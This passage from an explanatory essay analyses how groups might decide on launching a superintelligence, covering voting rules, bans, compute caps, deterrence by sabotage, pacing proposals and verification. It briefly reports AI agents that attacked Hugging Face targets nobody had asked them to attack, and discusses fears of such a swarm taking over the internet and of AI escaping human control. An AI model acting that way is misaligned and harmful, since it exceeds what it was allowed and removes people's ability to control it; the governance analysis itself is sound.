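Repeated votes make a simple majority more dangerous, just as repeated decisions did for single laboratories, but they make a stricter rule less likely to block a good launch permanently, because the laboratories can vote on it again. Requiring four of five votes looks like the best choice here, since it misses hardly any good launches and approves a harmful one less than 1 per cent of the time. If the laboratories make the same errors each time, later votes repeat the first and the single-vote figures still apply. A pessimistic laboratory's veto would then block a good launch until that laboratory changed its mind.

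### Weitzman's voting rule for geoengineering

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) also works out how large a majority a group should require when its members want different things. Its example is cooling the earth with reflective particles, which the economist Martin Weitzman thought might cost only about eight billion dollars a year. Public goods such as lower carbon emissions attract free riders, who leave the expense to others, but cooling is so cheap that the country that wants the most of it, the "free driver", imposes it on everyone.

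In his model, each country has a preferred level of cooling. Every unit above that level costs its citizens λ, and every unit below it costs them 1 − λ. The cost of too much is the greater, so λ is above one half. Suppose that the level rises by a small step. Everyone who already had enough loses λ, and everyone who wanted more gains 1 − λ. If F is the share of people who already have enough, the total cost to the world is lowest where the two effects balance:

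λ × F = (1 − λ) × (1 − F), so F = 1 − λ

Weitzman proved that a voting rule reaches this level. The rule requires a share λ of the votes to raise the amount of cooling and a share 1 − λ to lower it. He suggested, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, which makes λ three quarters. Three quarters of voters must then approve any increase, and one quarter can force a reduction.

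For example, suppose that five countries of equal size want 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10 units. Without a rule, the fifth country imposes 10. A simple majority settles on 4, the median. Weitzman's rule settles on 2, because only three of the five countries want to go from 2 to 4, which is less than three quarters, and only one wants to go back to 0, which is less than one quarter. With his weights, the total loss is 21 at 10 units, 6.5 at 4 units and 5 at 2 units.

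The same rule could choose a launch date. In the earlier example, five laboratories preferred 2034, 2037, 2040, 2042 and 2047. If three quarters of them must agree to bring the date forward and one quarter can postpone it, the launch takes place in 2042, whereas a majority vote would choose 2040 and the naive rule 2034. After the launch, a minority can no longer reverse the decision.

How large the majority should be depends on why voters disagree. Weitzman's voters disagree because they have different interests, while those in the basic model disagree because they make different errors. If votes are evidence about a shared fact, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a success is good, yes votes from nine of the fifteen laboratories in the earlier example are enough. If each no vote instead represents somebody whom the launch would harm nine times as much as it would help a supporter,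 the group needs 90 per cent in favour, or fourteen of the fifteen.

Weitzman called his proposal naive and acknowledged its limits. The proof requires everyone to have the same λ, international votes have seldom been binding, and he had no good answer to why a country would agree to join. He thought a free-driver problem might still be slightly easier to solve than a free-rider problem, because countries would not first have to argue about who pays.

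### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among those able to launch, mainly because these parties are usually easy to identify. But this group leans towards optimism about the project, because some who judged it bad have stopped developing the ability to launch.

The effect can be large. Suppose that many organisations once assessed a launch with V = −1, that only those that thought it good went on to build a system, and that half the variance in each organisation's error persists until the vote while the other half is new. Each builder then approves 39 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without this selection, and the chance that a majority of five approves rises from 3 per cent to 31 per cent. If six organisations that decided not to build also vote, the chance that a majority of the eleven approves falls to about 2 per cent.

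The decision could also include everyone who knows enough to judge. That would bring back many of the people who had given up, along with independent researchers. But outsiders may lack the crucial information, and telling them may be impossible or dangerous, as with the airborne HIV. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could then imagine what outsiders would choose if they knew the secret. This relies on the insiders to predict the outsiders' views fairly.

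The moral case for a wider vote is that a launch affects everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could start a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A two-to-one vote among the three would be a poor reason to go ahead. Weitzman's proposal partly widens the vote by weighting each country's vote by its population.

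Yi reports that scholars have faulted the Asilomar conference for treating risk as a technical matter and leaving out people whom the technology might affect. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's admission that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The scientists who kept the decision among themselves therefore had an interest in the result. Berg argues in their defence that they had raised the alarm despite that interest, and that journalists at the conference were free to report and criticise everything they heard.

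Condorcet's theorem cannot settle the dispute, because it assumes that one answer is correct. Whether a system will escape human control is a question of that kind, so a vote among well-informed people makes sense. How much risk humanity should accept is largely a question of values, on which experts in machine learning have no special authority. A group could therefore let experts estimate the risk and let a much wider public set the limit. Weitzman makes a similar point about λ. Ideally, he argues, a convention would choose it long before anyone is ready to act, when countries don't yet know which side they will be on.

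A vote restricted to the powerful can also strengthen their hold over everyone else. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare such a group to mafia bosses who run a cartel. Any boss could destroy the cartel by leaving, and society is better off if bosses leave whenever they disagree. If they learned to follow the majority, the cartel would last longer. Similarly, a few laboratories that always acted together might launch fewer harmful systems, but they would also be better able to impose their shared decisions on everyone else.

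There is also a case for excluding potential launchers from a vote if they won't respect the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that four out of five nations agree to vote on geoengineering and respect the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead with geoengineering whatever the result. It seems unfair to let it influence the others when it has given up nothing in return, and excluding it might encourage nations to accept the result.

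Excluding the fifth nation would not, however, change how often a harmful project goes ahead. If the fifth nation is in favour, it acts anyway. If it is against, the project needs three of the other four whether or not the fifth has a vote. At V = −1 the chance is 17 per cent with or without its vote, compared with 3 per cent if all five respect the result. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the fifth nation, which made no promise, and can be removed only by getting it to hold back.

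## Agreements and rules proposed for superintelligence

Many people now propose ways to get every potential launcher to hold back. Some proposals would reduce the number of actors able to launch, or make them share evidence. Others would raise the standard a system has to meet before launch, give somebody a veto, or punish those who break the rules. As of December 2026, most are still drafts or voluntary promises.

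### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory said in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023.

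If governments enacted the ban, nobody could lawfully launch a superintelligence, and scientists and the public would each have a veto over lifting the ban. The statement is one sentence long and has no legal force. It does not specify how much agreement counts as consensus or who would declare that the conditions had been met.

A strict consensus rule would be hard to satisfy without better evidence, even for a good launch. Suppose that consensus means approval by 90 per cent of a very large group of scientists, who judge independently with the errors of the basic model. Only launches worth at least +1.28 would pass. About 84 per cent of the scientists would approve a launch worth +1, so it would stay forbidden. Asking them again every year would not help much, because the share in favour barely changes between votes in a large group. But if better tests halved the scientists' typical error,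 about 98 per cent would approve the same launch.

Scientists are a long way from any such agreement. In the survey of December 2024, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more. A sovereign that accepts no further direction would also seem to fail the "controllably" condition, however good its goals were.

A commenter under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex 2025) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent of people wanted to hold off on superhuman AI for now and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The poll shows support for waiting, but to meet the second condition, a poll would have to show that people wanted a particular launch to go ahead, and somebody would have to decide which countries' citizens to ask.

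### Limits on computing power

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. The moratorium limits computing power because inspectors can count chips but cannot measure how good a laboratory expects its launch to be. The draft borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

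A cap on the computing power used for training reduces the number of potential launchers. A laboratory that greatly overestimates the value of a superintelligence still can't launch one that it can't train. But computing power is only a stand-in for capability. If better methods doubled what developers got out of each chip every year, after three years a fixed cap would allow systems that would have needed eight times the permitted computing power at the start, so the cap would have to keep falling.

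The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and proposes a halt to research that advances towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The agreement would also ban research that makes it harder to verify, presumably including research into training powerful systems on much less hardware. The halt would last until development could go ahead without the risks of extinction, instability and misuse. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than any risk limit considered so far, because nobody can reduce those risks to zero.

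The institute's researchers thought in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that new methods could weaken it and that governments lacked the political will. A year later, Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so the claim that the plan is technically sufficient needs a new defence.

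### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on a treaty might stop each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to use its nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a state would not try to build a destabilising AI because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project.

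Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They think the vulnerability of AI projects may soon produce such a standoff anyway, and they suggest ways to keep it stable. They distinguish this deterrence from a pivotal act, in which somebody uses a new and powerful AI to stop everyone else, because deterrence relies on abilities that states already have, such as cyberattacks.

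*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threats could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War. The standoff can be stable only if each side can see and damage what the other is building.

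MAIM works as both a penalty and a veto. Suppose three rival states could each sabotage a launch, and each would do so if it judged the launch harmful. A launch with V = −1 would survive only if all three wrongly approved of it, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time. A launch with V = +1 would survive only 60 per cent of the time, because each rival has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. In practice the good launch would survive less often than that, because a state might also sabotage a launch that was good for the world but benefited its rival more.

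A state can also start sabotage on its own. If four states could each attack a project, and an attack would do more harm than the project would, giving the attack a net value of −1, the chance that at least one state attacked under the naive rule would be just under 50 per cent. Deterrence could therefore stop some launches, but the decision to strike would then be subject to the curse.

*Against racing to AGI* grants that mutual deterrence, unlike racing, would slow both sides down, but objects that even limited sabotage risks military escalation. AI may also later help states guard their projects so well that covert sabotage stops working. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

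### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

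The employees who signed the open letter were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter therefore does not change how a company decides on a launch. But the long list of names gives each company evidence that people at its rivals are worried too, which makes a joint slowdown easier to propose. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage.

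Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues for slowing down because AI now helps build the next generation of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a devoted group against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

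His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training, and report incidents. Supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

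Evaluators embedded in several companies could pool evidence and tell one company that it was much more optimistic than the others about the same kind of system. The company might not discover this by itself. But a company that disagreed could still go ahead, and if every company relied on the same evaluators, the companies would all share the evaluators' mistakes.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both commitments but thinks the need to protect trade secrets has kept both companies from delivering the full access they promised.

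### A law or an agreement among companies

Voluntary evaluators cannot stop a launch, so Amodei has also asked for laws. In June 2026 he called for governments to have the power to block or reverse the release of a model that independent testers judged to pose an unacceptable risk (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). By November he wanted that power to cover training and use inside the company as well. The addition is important for a sovereign AI, because a company could launch one without ever releasing it to customers.

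*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the law on five principles. The table takes its details from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model before training, internal use and release, and disclose serious incidents | Shared evidence |
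| Testing and audits | A public agency or licensed testers examine models, and the authorities can block training, use or release | A veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's | Shared evidence |
| Waiting period | A much more capable model cannot help to improve its successor for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | More time to find errors |
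| Standards that rise with capability | The authorities can block a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities | A higher threshold and a veto |

The waiting period is for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next one.

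He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that carelessly caused harm would have to pay for it even if it had followed the new rules. This suggestion comes closest to a penalty of all those he makes. It suits ordinary accidents, but after an irreversible catastrophe there might be no court left to award damages.

A California law, SB 53, already requires companies to publish how they manage such risks. Mowshowitz doubts that written reports alone achieve much. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and keeps another as its real policy, and he expects that companies less concerned with safety could easily game a required report.

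Anthropic has begun applying some of the principles to itself. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is testing a 14-day waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

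On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They argue that people could lose control of even an AI with perfect goals if it were too far beyond human understanding.

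They suggest measuring the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. It also notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or any consequence for breaking the limit.

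Like the compute cap, an agreed limit on capability would put the most dangerous systems out of reach of every company that kept to it. The two plans differ mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei relies on the law because he thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

### What governments have agreed

The American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) calls a one-page voluntary pledge. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor may find evidence that a company has overlooked, but the accord has no legal force and nobody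 can use it to stop a launch.

The United States and China have mostly discussed how to handle accidents. In September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng talked about an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such a channel could make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous by stopping one side from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it would not affect either side's decision to launch.

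On 19 November Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The understanding covers only military operations, so a company could launch a civilian sovereign without breaching it.

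A few days before that meeting, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed a declaration on AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. If they succeed, fewer actors will be able to launch a stolen system. China did not sign, and its foreign ministry objected to closed groupings.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the four proposed safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of the companies, and public benefit. His government is seeking this agreement before it introduces a national AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international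 agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham himself accepts that the world can't wait for the summit. Christiano estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, which suggests that a lot could happen before the summit.

### The hold-out problem

A joint pause needs everyone's cooperation, so one actor who refuses can spoil it. How much a refusal matters depends on who refuses and why.

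Suppose that five laboratories could launch a superintelligence, and that the launch has V = −1. The table assumes that laboratories that sign a pledge never launch, that the others follow the naive rule, and that nobody launches out of fear of a rival.

| Who stays outside the pledge | Chance of a launch |
|---|---|
| All five laboratories | 58% |
| One, for reasons unrelated to its estimate | 16% |
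| Those that think the launch good, if half the variance in their errors is new by the time they decide | 28% |
| Those that think the launch good, if they never change their minds | 58% |

A pledge removes most of the risk even if one laboratory, chosen at random, doesn't sign. But in the last row it achieves nothing, because the only laboratories that sign would have held back anyway. Real pledges are probably closer to the third row. This is a reason to collect signatures early, before laboratories have formed firm views about a particular system, because a laboratory that signs while undecided is still bound if it later becomes too optimistic.

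Rivalry makes a single refusal more serious than the table shows. The signatories may expect the hold-out to launch, and some may then leave the pledge so they can launch first. OpenAI makes a similar complaint in its November proposal. It paused training its most capable models in September at what it calls a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

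A national law can bind every company in a country, but other countries remain free to decide for themselves. Suppose two countries have five laboratories each. With no law in either, a launch with V = −1 goes ahead 82 per cent of the time. If one country requires approval from a regulator who judges as well as a laboratory does, and whose errors are independent, the figure falls only to 62 per cent. If both do, it falls to 18 per cent, so most of the reduction comes from the second country's law. With both laws, a launch with V = +1 still goes ahead 97 per cent of the time.

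Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. A senior figure close to the British discussions nevertheless described the approach to Politico as almost "a coalition of the willing", according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Such a coalition could set standards that others later adopt, but if it included neither the United States nor China, its rules would not bind most of the likely launchers.

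A treaty could reassure hesitant states by taking effect only once both powers had joined. Neither power would then have to pause alone, but either could block the treaty for everyone by staying out.

### Whether anyone could check

Rivals who don't trust each other will want proof that the others are holding back, and some things are harder to prove than others. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity. A new training method is easier to hide because it may exist only in a few researchers' notes. Proving that a system is safe is even harder. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,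 calls for global action*.

Inspectors are also less likely to catch a secret project that takes less time to finish. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a project that takes six months. They catch it 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^6). If better methods shorten the project to two months, they catch it only 36 per cent of the time.

The penalty has to make up for the cheats who escape. If cheating brings a gain of G when it succeeds and a penalty of P when inspectors discover it, and d is the chance of discovery, then it doesn't pay as long as

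d × P > (1 − d) × G, so P > G × (1 − d) / d

If the chance of discovery is 74 per cent, a penalty of about a third of the gain is enough to deter a violation, but at 36 per cent the penalty must be nearly twice the gain. It may be impossible to impose any penalty on a state that already controls a superintelligence. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this will not be deterred by punishment after the launch, so discovery has to come before it.

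Inspectors can also accuse innocent states. If one state in ten runs a secret project, and inspectors find 74 per cent of those projects but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest states, nearly four accusations in ten are false. A treaty can allow for false accusations with second inspections and appeals, but a state that relies on sabotage may have to act on the first alarm.

Evaluators inside companies would see more than inspectors who count chips from outside, but so far only some American companies have let them in. Christiano expects that people will need AI systems to review other AI systems. If so, each side would have to trust the other's AI reviewers or agree on one that both could examine. Verification therefore looks feasible for a limit on large training runs, if both powers admit inspectors and training methods don't become much cheaper. It looks doubtful for a ban on research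 or a promise that a system is safe.

### Objections to bans and limits

People who think superintelligence is distant or harmless see these rules as restrictions with no benefit. If sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus are right, the harm a rule does depends on its form. A ban on superintelligence alone would restrict little until somebody came close to building one, while a low cap on computing power would immediately hold back ordinary, useful AI.

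A rule can also come too early even if the danger is real. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for studying the problems that matter, and the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He believes today's models can teach researchers a great deal. Someone who thinks current systems are still nothing like a superintelligence could ask the same question about a pause now.

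Others fear those who would hold the veto. The software entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, in remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduces, objects that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who could shut it down. He adds that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let them keep everyone else out. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". In the model, a single regulator approves a launch with V = −1 only 16 per cent of the time, but this assumes the regulator is honest and unbiased. A regulator that gained power from every refusal might never approve any launch.

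Karpf (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same distrust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for the race to slow down. The leading company gains if every company keeps its present place. Karpf sees this as a reason to move power away from company heads, while Le Pogam worries more about the state. Laws could partly answer both objections if courts could overturn a regulator's decisions and companies had no say in choosing their evaluators.

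The most influential objection in Washington is that a pause would give China the lead. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules for these systems. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting, "We must stay ahead." The model of rival launchers gives this view some support, since a careful actor does better to launch first if it expects a much more careless one to launch. The argument is weaker if the other side would also prefer to wait, or if the leader's own launch is nearly as dangerous as its rival's.

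Seeking a lead first can make an agreement harder to reach, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals, whereas Washington wants to be two years ahead before it negotiates. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He thinks this is still enough time for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can also slow China down in other ways, such as by limiting chip sales. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

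Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first is an objection to a pause that China ignores, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, his case depends on the other two reasons, and even a treaty that solved the hold-out problem would not change his mind.

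## Does history speak for or against acting alone?

Every remedy described so far requires people who believe in a project to hold back because others doubt it. Many admired historical figures refused to do that, a difficulty that Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. They suggest testing the principle of conformity against history, and concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone had followed it, because much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed.

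### Ellsberg and Galileo

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, as its main historical example. In 1971 he gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Many other people had the clearance to read the documents, and presumably most of them thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have expected to lose and kept quiet.

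In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues write that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth moves round the sun. They call this implication embarrassing, and the journal version leaves Galileo out.

Galileo is a doubtful example of a unilateralist situation, according to a note in the working paper. It is unclear whether many other people could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. The Church, for instance, had its own authority to protect.

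Galileo's case also shows a limit of "comply in action, defy in thought". A laboratory that loses a vote on a launch can still argue for it, but Galileo was forbidden to argue for his view. Complying would have suppressed the kind of dissent that improves a group's judgement. Publishing also differs from launching because a book does little until it convinces readers, and other astronomers could have pointed out any errors in Galileo's.

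### Four replies

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that people may remember successes better than failures. Suppose 100 people acted alone, and 10 did great good, worth +5 each, while 90 did modest harm, worth −1 each. The total is −40. If historians recorded every success but only one failure in ten, the recorded total would be +41.

Some cases are hard to count for or against acting alone. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were right.

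The second reply is that the imagined vote may include too few people. If the American public and opponents of the war abroad had a say, Ellsberg might have expected to win. A wider vote wouldn't help Galileo, since most people in the seventeenth century would probably have voted against him too. It would also count against a lone laboratory's launch today, because 64 per cent of people in the poll quoted earlier wanted to hold off on superhuman AI for now.

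The third reply is that the curse may have done good. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, a tendency towards rash action would have brought them closer to the right balance. The basic model shows how this could work. Suppose that five people could each start a project, and that fear of punishment stops each of them unless their estimate of its value is above 1.13, which happens to be the best threshold for five. If they also raise their threshold by another 1.13 to allow for the curse, they correct for it twice. The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier comparisons, that half of all projects are worth +1 and half −1, so a perfect judge would average 0.50.

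| What restrains the five | Threshold | V = −1 goes ahead | V = +1 goes ahead | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 58% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| Fear alone, or the principle alone | 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| Fear and the principle together | 2.26 | 0.3% | 42% | 0.21 |

Correcting for the curse twice is as bad on average as not correcting at all, because the group then misses more than half of the good projects. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

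Their last reply, which appears only in the working paper, is that past innovators may have been lucky. A gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll may still win. A long run of lucky wins would be unlikely if each bet were independent. Somebody who makes 100 independent even-money bets, each with a 40 per cent chance of winning, comes out ahead only about 2 per cent of the time. But past innovators may in effect have all made the same bet, that science and innovation would turn out well, and a single bet with the same odds wins 40 per cent of the time.

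This reply is the least satisfying, because it could excuse any run of successes. But it matters which reply is true, because if past mavericks were merely lucky, people should adopt the principle now, whereas if they were useful because everyone else was too timid, people should adopt it only where the timidity has gone. Bostrom and colleagues think the timidity may largely have gone from science, which now gives prizes for originality and for being first. AI companies also compete to be first, so excessive deference to one another is unlikely to be their main fault.

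### Petrov, Schindler, Semmelweis and Tubman

In *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Hornbein (2020) argues that the old restraints on acting alone still hold. People go along with a group even when it is plainly wrong, as the psychologist Solomon Asch found in his conformity experiments. They are loyal to friends, and institutions punish dissenters with anything from lost promotions to prison. Above all, finding better ways to do things is hard. A general rule against acting alone would therefore slow progress almost everywhere.

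Hornbein accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special caution. But he thinks that people already understand the dangers there, and that altruists acting alone are at most a small part of the problem. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do.

As further evidence, he lists four people who did great good by acting alone. Their situations differ a good deal, and not all fit the model.

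Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system wrongly indicated incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Nobody else was in his position that night, so he was not the most optimistic of several people who could have acted. If anything he resembled a spoiler, since he held up a process that could have ended in nuclear war. Unlike a laboratory that launched a superintelligence alone, he acted to prevent an irreversible step rather than to take one.

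Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner, saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis by employing them. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back repeatedly to lead others out. Many people could have done something similar, but the Nazis and the slaveholders were not well-meaning people who judged the rescues to be less beneficial. The people most affected would have supported both rescuers. If ten more people had made the same judgement as Schindler, more lives would have been saved, and having more people act would have done no harm.

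Ignaz Semmelweis fits the model best. In 1847 he made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Doctors in other hospitals could have tried it, but many thought he was wrong. However, he could test his idea in one clinic, count the deaths, and drop the practice if it failed.

Readers of the essay made similar objections. One argued that the Galileo and Ellsberg cases break the assumption that everyone is pursuing the same common good, because the Church had different values and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The same reader thought the curse applies better to groups whose members joined because they share an aim.

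Another reader, whose advice was to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", warned against simply counting how many people hold a view. Suppose that nine tenths of a population take their opinion from one guru, while the rest follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. Acting on the guru's view would follow the majority but rely on one person's judgement. If every source is right 80 per cent of the time and three independent dissenters contradict the guru, the odds are 16 to 1 that the dissenters are right. A lone laboratory could make the same argument if all its rivals relied on one faulty safety test. But the argument also weakens the case for a unanimous decision to launch when the laboratories share the same errors.

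The essay's readers also disagreed about whether the present is different from the past. One thought that unilateral action is good "until it suddenly isn't", and that technology has now entered a new phase. Another answered that people in every age could say this, and that many feared inventions, from new metals to new trade routes, had not led to disaster. A third replied that the inventor of the machine gun affected only when it was built, because somebody else would have built it slightly later, whereas some inventions could now end human history. But a launch would also affect only the timing if a rival would soon launch the same system.

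### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong accepts the theory but asks where it is needed, because he thinks society already limits the damage in most fields. Drug trials catch dangerous molecules, for example, and international negotiations make countries share their estimates. Courts, politics, markets and universities are adversarial, so they can make good use of people's biases by setting them against each other. Armstrong compares this to the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's view that traditions hold a collective wisdom that no individual has.

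On this account, Semmelweis and Galileo could safely be stubborn because others would eventually check their claims. A rule of personal caution would add little and could do harm by stopping ideas before anyone had tested them.

Armstrong names three areas where the checks fail. One is tail risk, a small chance of an enormous disaster. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. The researchers defended their work with the usual tools, such as internal reviews and reviews by scientists with similar priorities. Those tools had developed for ordinary projects, and nobody had reason to think they would work for a virus that might escape and cause a pandemic.

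Weak regulation is another. When companies began to add lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments were not equipped to detect or control pollution. The product's designer should have been much more careful, because nobody else was likely to catch a mistake. New technology is the third, since governments seldom regulate it in advance. Armstrong worries most about large companies. A small company's mistake is easier to regulate away, but a large company can bring an innovation to huge numbers of people at once and make it too popular to withdraw.

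He wrote in 2016 that future AI, but not the AI of that time, belonged in all three categories. A decade later, governments have begun to regulate AI, but the White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force and current safety tests have serious limits. His argument also implies that the need for caution depends on the institutions in place. If a regulator with reliable tests could veto a launch, a laboratory could propose one with a clearer conscience, just as the malaria researcher in his example passes a promising molecule along.

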